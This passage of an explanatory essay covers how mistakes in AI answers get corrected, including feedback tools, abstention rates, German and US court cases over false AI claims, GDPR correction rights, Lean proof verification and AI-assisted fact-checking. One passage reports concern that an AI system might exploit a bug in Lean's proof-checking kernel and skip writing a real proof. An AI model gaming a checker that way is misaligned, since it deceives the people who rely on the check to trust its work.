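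Google warns in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that overviews "can and will make mistakes", and says that feedback helps it improve them for everyone. According to an older version of Google's instructions, a user reports a mistake by clicking the thumbs-down icon and choosing a category, and can add details. For the Gemini app, Google explains in *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* that people review feedback and that the company uses it to improve its products. Google keeps reviewed feedback and related conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Disconnecting them is good for privacy, but it must also make it hard to reply to the person who reported the mistake.

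In *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, Gomez says that an error report to Perplexity should include a link to the question, a description of the error and the result the user expected. These details are almost everything an errata list would need, but they go to Perplexity's staff rather than to other readers.

None of the three companies appears to notify people who received a wrong answer after correcting it, or to publish a log of corrected answers. Someone who later gets the right answer can't tell that the system used to give a different one. The companies announce new models in release notes, but the notes don't list which facts the old model got wrong.

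Google has occasionally discussed its mistakes in public. In 2024 it published *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the "odd and erroneous overviews" that people were sharing on social media. The company added that a very large number of the screenshots were fake. A public log would have helped Google as much as its users, because without one nobody outside the company could tell a real answer that Google had since fixed from a fake one.

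Google also sometimes replies to individual complaints. When users objected to an overview about race, it answered on X that the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages" and that its teams were looking into it, but it didn't offer a correction. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* notes that such replies are rare. They also reach only people who see the exchange.

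### How newspapers do it

Newspapers have a much better system for telling readers about mistakes. The New York Times prints corrections and adds them to the articles on its website. The Guardian adds a dated footnote to an amended article and publishes significant corrections in a regular column. These notices show later readers what changed and give earlier readers a place to check for corrections. Journals that retract a study also leave a public record of the mistake.

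Newspaper correction notices have limits. Most people who read the original article never go back to it, and newspapers commonly fix typos without a note. An editor can also change a web page without telling anyone. But an ordinary web page is the same for everyone who opens it at a given moment, so outsiders can save copies and compare them.

In September 2026, OpenAI changed the hallucination rates on the launch page for its model Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) used copies in the Internet Archive to show that Astra's listed rate had fallen from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours, and the previous model's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. The new numbers may well be more accurate, but readers could ask about the change only because the archive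 had saved the old ones, which it would not do for a private chat.

One writer can keep a public list of corrections without a newspaper's staff. Early Printed Books has such a list online for a book about early printing, with page numbers, the wrong and right words, and thanks to the readers who found the mistakes, including one who corrected a correction.

AI companies can't issue corrections exactly as publishers do, because a mistake in an AI answer has no page number and may have appeared in many different wordings. They could instead publish the false claim with its correction. An entry might read "Some answers before 3 December gave the Eiffel Tower's height as 324 metres; it is 330." This would be practical for mistakes that a company has confirmed and that probably reached many people, but much less so for a mistake that appeared once. Companies would also have to leave out claims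 about private people, because publishing them would spread them further.

AI companies also have an advantage over printers and newspapers, because they can often identify who received an error. A printer rarely knew who had bought a book, but ChatGPT and Gemini save many users' conversations in their accounts. In principle, a company could search those conversations for the wrong claim and add a notice to the chats that contain it. Many people would dislike having their conversations searched, and the notice would miss deleted chats and anyone who saw an AI Overview without signing in. It might still be worth doing for a dangerous error, such as a wrong drug dose.

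### What a central repair can do

AI answers are easier to correct than books in one important way. When a company fixes the version of a system that everybody uses, all future answers can improve at once, and readers don't have to write in the corrections themselves.

Nobody could correct every copy of a printed edition at once. After a 1631 Bible was printed without the "not" in the commandment against adultery, Charles I ordered all the copies burned, yet about 11 are known to survive, according to Gonville & Caius College. An old medical handbook with the wrong dose is more dangerous, because it looks as reliable as it did when it was new and its owner may never see the erratum.

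Suppose 1,000 people a day receive a wrong answer, and the company fixes the system after 30 days. The fix doesn't help the 30,000 people who already have the answer, but it protects 365,000 others over the next year. A correction notice that reached a tenth of the first group would help 3,000 people. If a company could do only one, it should fix the system. But it can do both, and the 30,000 include the people most likely to have repeated the mistake to others.

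The advantage of central correction also depends on the repair working for every wording of the question, and on everyone using the repaired system. People who downloaded an open-weight model keep the old version until they replace it, and saved chats and shared links still show the old answer. Central changes can also spread errors. If an engineer "corrects" a fact that was right, millions of people may get the new mistake the same day, without an older edition to check it against, as they might have with a book.

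### Saying "I don't know"

Abstention, in which a model answers "I don't know" instead of guessing, prevents some errors that would otherwise need correcting. It also gives the reader a reason to look elsewhere, which a confident guess does not.

Leading models differ widely in how often they abstain from answering. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests this with 3,000 factual questions that models answer without web search or other tools (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)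 reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong, because the rate leaves out every question it got right. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It guessed wrongly on 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of the whole test. The company also gives each model an overall score, which for both Gemini models equals the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If the same formula holds for Claude Opus 5.5, its score of 48 and its rate of 50% imply that it got about 65% right. For every 1,000 questions, the three models would give roughly these results:

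| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 45 | 375 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 |

Claude Opus 5.5 apparently has the most knowledge, but it also gives nearly nine times as many wrong answers as Argon. The two Gemini models show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Carbon gets 100 more questions right than Argon but makes about 25 more mistakes. Most people would accept that for a pub quiz, but they might prefer the model that leaves half the questions unanswered if they were asking about drug doses.

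Models guess partly because developers have rewarded them for it. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests that give a point for a right answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one encourage models to attempt every question. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average (0.1 − 0.9), so abstaining is better. The large gap between Google's models and the others suggests that developers can reduce guessing if they want to.

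These rates come from hard questions, and chatbots that can search will find many of the answers a model can't supply from its training. Abstention is useful there too, since a model that can detect the limits of what it learned can search instead of guessing. But abstention doesn't prevent errors that a model makes with high confidence. For example, a model that learned the Eiffel Tower's old height from hundreds of guidebooks is likely to give that height rather than abstain.

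## Who is responsible for a false AI answer

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which reported mistakes to fix. A court or regulator can force them to act, but only if the law holds them responsible for the answer.

The person responsible for a printed book was usually easy to find. The imprint, a few lines on the title page or at the end of the book, named the printer or publisher and often gave an address. Readers could send corrections there, and someone the book had libelled knew whom to sue. Governments wanted imprints mainly so they could punish people who printed seditious books. A British law of 1799 required printers to put their name and address on almost everything they printed.

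From the 1660s, some printers of banned books used a false imprint naming Pierre Marteau, a Cologne publisher who never existed. A genuine imprint didn't guarantee that a book was true, but a publisher who could lose money over a false statement had a reason to check it before printing.

### The maker, the cited site and the user

Although AI Overviews appear on Google's own page, Google's lawyers have argued that the company isn't responsible for them as a publisher would be, because an overview only summarises what other websites say. If they are right, people harmed by an overview have to complain to those websites, which doesn't help when the model has added a claim that none of the pages makes.

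Blaming the user makes little sense, because someone who only asks a question and reads the reply has told nobody anything false. A blogger who publishes the reply is responsible for the post, but suing the blogger won't change the answer the next person gets from the chatbot.

That leaves the company that offers the system. It controls the model, the search and the rules for when an answer appears, although nobody there read the answer before the user did. This company doesn't have to be the one that made the model, since any business can put a chatbot on its website. In May 2026, a higher regional court in Hamm, Germany, ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had credited its doctors with specialist titles they didn't hold. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, the court relied on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice,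 Germany's highest civil court.

### The Munich case

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggests that word when people type the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, ignored letters and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A second search six days later produced similar accusations.

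Google's system had mixed up the publisher with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishing house or its subsidiary, according to the judgment, LG München I (2026). (LG stands for *Landgericht*, a regional court.)

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers demanded by letter and email that Google stop. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. The publishers say that another search on 10 February produced an overview with similar main points. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The overviews later changed, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

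On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order was a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant on documents and sworn statements without a full trial. The court didn't award the publishers any damages.

### Why the court held Google responsible

Under German law, anyone who causes or knowingly contributes to a violation of another person's rights must end it at that person's demand, even if not at fault. The Federal Court of Justice has applied this rule leniently to search engines. An operator that only lists other people's pages doesn't have to act until it receives specific notice of an obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole web in advance and people need search engines to use the internet.

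The Munich court decided that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, so this leniency doesn't apply. It based this partly on the form of the text. The overviews answered the question with a "yes", organised the material under headings that the cited pages didn't use, and gave advice. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced them.

The court gave more weight to the fact that some claims had no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies. According to PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, the German publishers' and booksellers' association stated in an affidavit that no connection existed.

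The court's remaining ground was that the publishers would otherwise have had too little protection. They couldn't sue the cited websites over a claim those websites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to remove a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. The court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained twice. It also noted that people can search the web without overviews, and that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.

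Google argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overviews also made sense without the links and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claims for them if everyone had to check every link. The court's reasoning is consistent with the evidence that very few people open the sources.

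Google also argued that there was nothing left to forbid because the false text no longer appeared. But the answers varied from search to search, and Google couldn't rule out that the claims would return. The court therefore wanted a binding promise backed by a penalty, which Google hadn't given.

### The claims that failed

The publishers lost on two points, one of which was the statement that they worked with a particular debt-collection company. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers offered no evidence that it was false.

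The other statement was that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court said that neither overview contained this statement, and that it couldn't forbid a conclusion readers might draw. This is puzzling, because the first overview, which appears as an image in the judgment, ends by warning of a well-known scheme that does both. The court may have taken this warning to describe the scheme and not the publishers, but it didn't explain.

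Some of the claims Google lost on may have been partly true. Google submitted reviews in which customers complained of poor service and of paid subscriptions that never arrived. But German law required Google to prove that seriously damaging factual claims were true, and the court held that reviews by unknown customers were not sufficient proof. It therefore treated the claims as untrue, without establishing what had happened to those customers.

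### The appeal and other German rulings

Google said in June that it would appeal the German ruling. The company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews work in general (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The ruling was not yet final then (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No appeal court appears to have published a decision by early December.

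The regional court in Aachen has already followed the Munich reasoning. In August 2026, a doctor learned from a colleague that Google's AI Mode was attributing to the doctor a suspension and a criminal conviction that belonged to a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google that day, but Google refused to act. The court issued an injunction on 24 September, less than four weeks later, according to Pfitzer (2026) in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*.

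The Aachen court reasoned that Google could easily have checked the complaint by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI, which would have answered that the statements were false. This is a poor test, because the AI might have given the same answer even if the doctor had been wrong. Comparing the disputed answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is a better test.

A false AI answer can also be hard to discover and prove, a difficulty that libelled people seldom had with books. In this case, the doctor might never have learned of the answer without the colleague's help, and it could have changed before anyone recorded it. Pfitzer, a lawyer, advises people in this position to save a screenshot with the search terms, date and time.

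A Berlin court took a different view of Google's role four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its products under its trademarks. In LG Berlin II (2026), the court rejected the claim because it found that Google neither steered the content of the answers nor presented it as its own advertising, but only provided the technical means for showing other people's content. This is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that only Google influences the algorithms. But the Berlin court was applying trademark law, where the question is whether a company uses a brand name in its own commercial communication, so its ruling could be right even if Google loses the Munich appeal.

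Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging on liability, and also mentions a Hamburg decision about something a chatbot made up and one from Frankfurt. The Frankfurt ruling supports that view less strongly than the others. Plastic surgeons lost their case there in September 2025 because the overview they objected to was not false when read in full. The judges said only that an incorrect overview could be unlawful under competition law, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*. None of these decisions binds courts elsewhere in Germany the way a Federal Court of Justice ruling would in practice.

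### Defamation cases in the United States

*Walters v. OpenAI* ended in a ruling on the merits. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented a complaint that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl soon found out that the accusation was false and never published it.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three reasons. Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings about mistakes and had reason to doubt the answer, so a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth, which US law required him to show because he was a public figure. He also hadn't suffered any harm. Since each of these reasons was enough to decide the case, the ruling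 doesn't show that a warning would protect a company sued by someone who had lost customers over a false answer.

In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company says it did lose customers. It sued in 2025 over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Google moved the case from state to federal court, and Wolf River asked to have it sent back. That dispute doesn't affect whether the overview was defamatory. If a court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will have an easier task than Walters did, because it can win by proving negligence.

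In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI systems generated false accusations that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes, and continued to do so after he complained. A Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed in July 2026. At this stage, a judge normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would be enough for a valid claim. Starbuck still has to prove them, so the decision doesn't mean that Google defamed him.

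The German and Georgia rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the plaintiffs wanted different things. The publishers wanted Google to stop, which German law let them demand without showing that Google had been careless. Walters wanted damages, which depend on fault. In both countries, a complaint makes it hard for the company to say it didn't know about a false statement. But if the chatbot later makes a different false accusation, the company can still argue that it knew only about the first.

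### The right to correct personal data

EU data protection law gives individuals another way to challenge a false answer, even if it doesn't damage their reputation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must keep personal data accurate, and people can demand the correction of inaccurate data about themselves, even just a wrong date of birth. LG München I held that the two publishers couldn't rely on the GDPR because it protects people, not companies.

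The right to have false personal data corrected is difficult to apply to a chatbot. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking all other information about the person.

A year later noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number of children. ChatGPT had since begun to search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. These complaints present noyb's interpretation of the law, and a regulator or court may disagree with it.

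How a company must correct a false statement about someone depends largely on whether its model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that models don't, because they store only numbers that describe patterns in language. On this view, the right to correction applies to the model's answers, and a company can satisfy it by keeping the false statement out of them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded later that year that whether a model contains personal data varies by model and depends partly on how easily someone could extract the data. If a model contains the data, its maker may have to change the model itself, which is much harder than filtering its answers.

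The board's task force on ChatGPT also said that a warning about possible mistakes doesn't satisfy the accuracy rule by itself. This is close to the Munich court's reply about links, since in both cases the company can't make the reader responsible for an answer's accuracy.

### What liability does to the answers

Legal responsibility gives companies a reason to take complaints seriously. Google sent the publishers to a web form and refused the doctor's request. After the two injunctions, it would risk a fine if it let the same claims appear again. The threat of a fine is most useful for errors about people and businesses too obscure to attract press attention, because a company otherwise loses little by ignoring them.

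The main argument against liability is that it can lead providers to remove good answers along with bad ones. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, warns that treating every AI answer as the provider's own statement could encourage "overly restrictive content moderation". Suppose Google shows overviews about 1,000 businesses with bad reputations. 990 of the overviews are accurate and ten are wrong, and each wrong one costs Google €10,000 in legal expenses. That averages €100 per business, probably far more than Google earns from those searches. The cheapest response is to drop all 1,000 overviews, although the accurate ones might have saved readers a lot of money.

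If the company were liable only when it ignored a complaint, it could check the ten disputed overviews and keep the rest. But dishonest businesses can complain too, and the Munich court's rule on evidence would help them. If Google can't rely on customer reviews to prove an accusation, it may find it safer to delete a true warning than to defend it.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the false accusation, but also from crediting Hood for his role and from answering questions about anyone else called Brian Hood.

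That example involves only a handful of names, and there is little evidence on how often companies withhold good answers because of legal risk. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but offered no evidence. Newspapers have long been liable for what they print and still publish accusations, but they can check each one before publication. No company could do that by hand for billions of AI answers. It therefore seems more reasonable to require companies to compare an answer with its sources after a complaint than to require them to guarantee every answer in advance. Requiring a check after a complaint would have helped both the publishers and the doctor, and it would not affect most accurate answers.

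Even a well-designed rule wouldn't cover most factual mistakes. A person who follows wrong medical advice may be able to sue over the injury, and a consumer association could sue the cosmetic clinic because its chatbot had misled potential customers. But if a chatbot gives the wrong height for the Eiffel Tower, or the wrong year for a novel, nobody loses money or reputation. Readers could once write to the publisher named in the imprint about such a mistake. Readers of an AI answer can click the thumbs-down button, but they have no legal right to a correction.

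## AI as a checker of claims

AI can help readers find out that an answer is wrong, even if they can't make a company correct it. Checking a printed claim took a person with enough time and knowledge, and some errors lasted for centuries because no such person looked. Software can now do part of this work, and in mathematics it can check some proofs far more reliably than a human reader can.

### How a computer checks a proof

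Journals usually check a proof by asking experts to read it, which can take months, and even experts miss errors. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an AI model's attempts at ten research problems, says such work is hard to verify without expert review.

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. It appeared in 2013 and spares mathematicians much of their repeated checking by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

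Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n). Since m + n is a whole number, the sum is even. In Lean, each step has to follow from a definition, a basic assumption called an axiom, or a theorem that Lean has already checked. The step from 2m + 2n to 2(m + n) can use a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. If the proof had 2(m − n) there by mistake, Lean would reject it.

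*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a Lean proof counts only if a small program called the kernel accepts it. The result doesn't depend on whether the author is famous, careful or even human. When a fellow of the Royal Society reported on a new book, the other fellows mostly had to trust the report, but someone who doubts a Lean proof can run the kernel again.

The kernel is itself software and can have bugs. In 2026 AI systems became very good at finding them, and in August Lean's developers published two reports on flaws in the kernel. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a flaw instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen one do this unless someone asked it to.

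The main defence against a bug in a proof checker is to check the proof with several programs written by different people, because the programs are unlikely to share the bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method can't accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory has no contradictions. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision.

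The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This apparent circularity would cause trouble only if a bug had made the official kernel accept a bad proof about con-leche, and con-leche and the official kernel then accepted the same false theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. At 50 lines to a page, it would fill 850 books of 400 pages, so no referee could have read it.

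The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people ran the code on their own machines without errors and produced the same file of raw proof steps.
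- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

The first check was unusually easy because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had presented the statement more than a year before the proof. Alpöge therefore had no opportunity to choose a slightly different statement that was easier to prove.

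On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled and that one independent checker had gone through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. A similar tie would give a human referee a conflict of interest, but it matters much less here because other people ran the same programs and got the same results.

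Not everyone has a computer that can check a very large proof. Anthropic had produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved on paper. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes trying to check the code and quickly running out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the check succeeded. People without such a machine have to rely on those who have one, but the people doing the checking don't have to know or trust one another.

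Ordinary papers need far less computing power, but until recently few mathematicians had the time to translate their work into Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results. AI has therefore made this kind of checking much easier, although the kernel that checks the proofs is an ordinary program, not a language model.

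### What people still have to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are whole numbers greater than zero and n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts this version as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it.

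A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required n to be both more than 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true because no such n exists. Lean would accept a short proof, but that proof would establish nothing about Fermat's equation.

A tool called Comparator takes two files, one with a theorem's statement and one with its proof, according to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's software index. It checks that the proof matches the statement and uses only permitted axioms. A person then has to read only the first file and the definitions it relies on.

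Those definitions can be long. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of a theorem that lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

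A correct proof may also lack proper citations. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, some mathematicians objected that an earlier batch of OpenAI results used other people's ideas without proper credit. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

Some Lean experts also worry about moving too fast. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale, but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

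### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that reported solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error, such as a minus in place of a plus, had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two.

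About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A sign error is the kind of mistake that Lean catches, as in the even-number example. The other manuscripts without code may be correct, but someone has to read each of the roughly 400 to find out. If each took an expert a week, checking them all would take nearly eight years of work.

The Lean code also covers less than it may seem to. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't even state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 42% of the results as having a complete Lean proof. They noted in October that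 nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena described these checks as still incomplete, but saw no reason to expect them to fail.

OpenAI handled the three withdrawals much as a good journal would. Each withdrawn manuscript includes an explanation of what went wrong, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, and lists the changes in a public history. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for new mathematics.

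OpenAI withdrew the two dependent manuscripts along with the faulty one, whereas papers that cite a retracted study often stay in print without a warning. This was easier for OpenAI because it had published all three. Lean makes dependencies easier to trace even between papers by different authors, since a formal proof identifies every earlier theorem it uses. If one of those theorems is found to be faulty, a program can list everything that depends on it.

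The manuscripts are easier to correct in public than ChatGPT's answers because each has a title, a fixed text and a place where readers can find the latest version. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company also published rules for revising and citing the manuscripts, after consulting an independent group of mathematicians. AI-written text can therefore have the safeguards of print if the AI's maker publishes the same text for everyone.

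### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

Most everyday claims can't be translated into Lean. To check whether a politician said something, a person has to find evidence and judge it, and many people now ask a chatbot to do this for them. On the social network X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Grok replies in public, so other people who see the post can read the reply.

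*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examines about 1.67 million English-language requests to check claims on X, made to Grok or Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all users' interactions with the two bots. When both bots had rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false, and in the remaining third they differed less sharply.

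The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the humans' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7%. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so even an excellent bot could not have agreed with all of them. The version of Grok available to software developers did better than the bot on X, and agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another.

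In an experiment with 1,592 US adults, reading the bots' ratings made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when people knew that a rating came from Grok, their response depended partly on their political party. Readers who already think a checker is biased may reject its ratings even when the evidence is good.

An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with ChatGPT's assessments. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its assessments didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when ChatGPT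 was unsure about them.

Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and the newer ones are probably more accurate. But a chatbot's verdict can also change when someone asks again, as Kirsten and colleagues found, while everyone who reads a human fact-checker's article sees the same verdict.

### Finding mistakes in experts' work

AI is more useful when it points to a specific mistake that a person can check. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor. The percentage doesn't measure how many mistakes GPT-5 missed, but all 263 had gotten through peer review.

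Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found something similar without looking for it. They gave 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got the final answer right on 49. Several of those 49 had at first counted as wrong because they differed from the experts' solutions, which turned out to contain the mistakes.

Chatbots did much worse at recognising retracted papers, mostly because the text of a paper doesn't show that a journal has retracted it. With a wrong formula, the evidence is on the page and a physicist can redo the calculation. The AI system's report can be useful even if the system isn't reliable. If one report in six is a false alarm, the author loses some time but doesn't have to change anything.

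### Why some claims are easier to check than others

A mechanical check makes even an unreliable AI system useful. If a model writes a correct proof only once in 20 attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The proof checker Lean rejects the incorrect ones, so the mathematician never has to look at them. But if a model gives 100 conflicting accounts of how a king died, having the right one among them doesn't help a reader who has no way to identify it.

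The same method works for some software. An AI system converted zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data, according to slides from Lean (2026). The proof is possible because programmers can say exactly what zlib should do, which would be much harder to do for a good search engine.

Historical claims can seldom be tested exactly, because the evidence may be missing or exist only on paper. To discredit the story that Laurens Coster invented printing, Renouard had to examine a manuscript in The Hague. An AI system that had read only printed books would have found the story repeated in many of them. It could still have helped Renouard decide which manuscript to examine by tracing those books back to their common source, Jonghe.

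With breaking news, the evidence needed to check a claim may not exist yet, and a verdict that was reasonable in the morning may be wrong by evening. If ten websites report an explosion and all rely on one mistaken witness, a chatbot that compares them will find that they agree. It can warn readers that the reports share a source, but somebody still has to go to the scene or call the police to find out what happened.

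Some disputes continue even when everyone has the same evidence. In the Munich case, the AI Overview described an online shop as known for dubious business practices. An AI system could count customer complaints and check whether the customers' subscriptions arrived. People would still have to decide how many complaints make a business dubious, and the court and the customers might disagree.

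## Shared texts, individual answers and what a public accepts as true

People who disagree about whether an online shop is dubious can have a useful argument if they look at the same evidence. In the Munich case, the judges and both sides' lawyers had copies of the same AI Overviews, so they could quote a sentence and argue about what it meant.

Public argument needs texts, figures or records that all sides can consult, though these don't have to be right. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close an old bridge, and an engineer reports that it is safe for cars but not for lorries. One resident thinks the report is too cautious, and another thinks the engineer missed some rust. Each can point to the page they object to, and a third resident can check for the rust. If they each ask a chatbot instead, the answers may emphasise different things, and an objection to one may not apply to the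 others.

Relying on AI answers carries two opposite risks. Each person might get a different answer, leaving people without a common text to argue about. Or a few systems might give everyone the same answer, so that nobody comes across a reason to doubt it. Both can happen at once. Chatbots could adjust their emphasis for each person and still all leave out the same fact, because no page they learned from mentions it.

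### Answers that depend on who is asking

Answers already vary between runs and between chatbots. Personalisation, in which a system uses information about a user to shape its replies, can add lasting differences.

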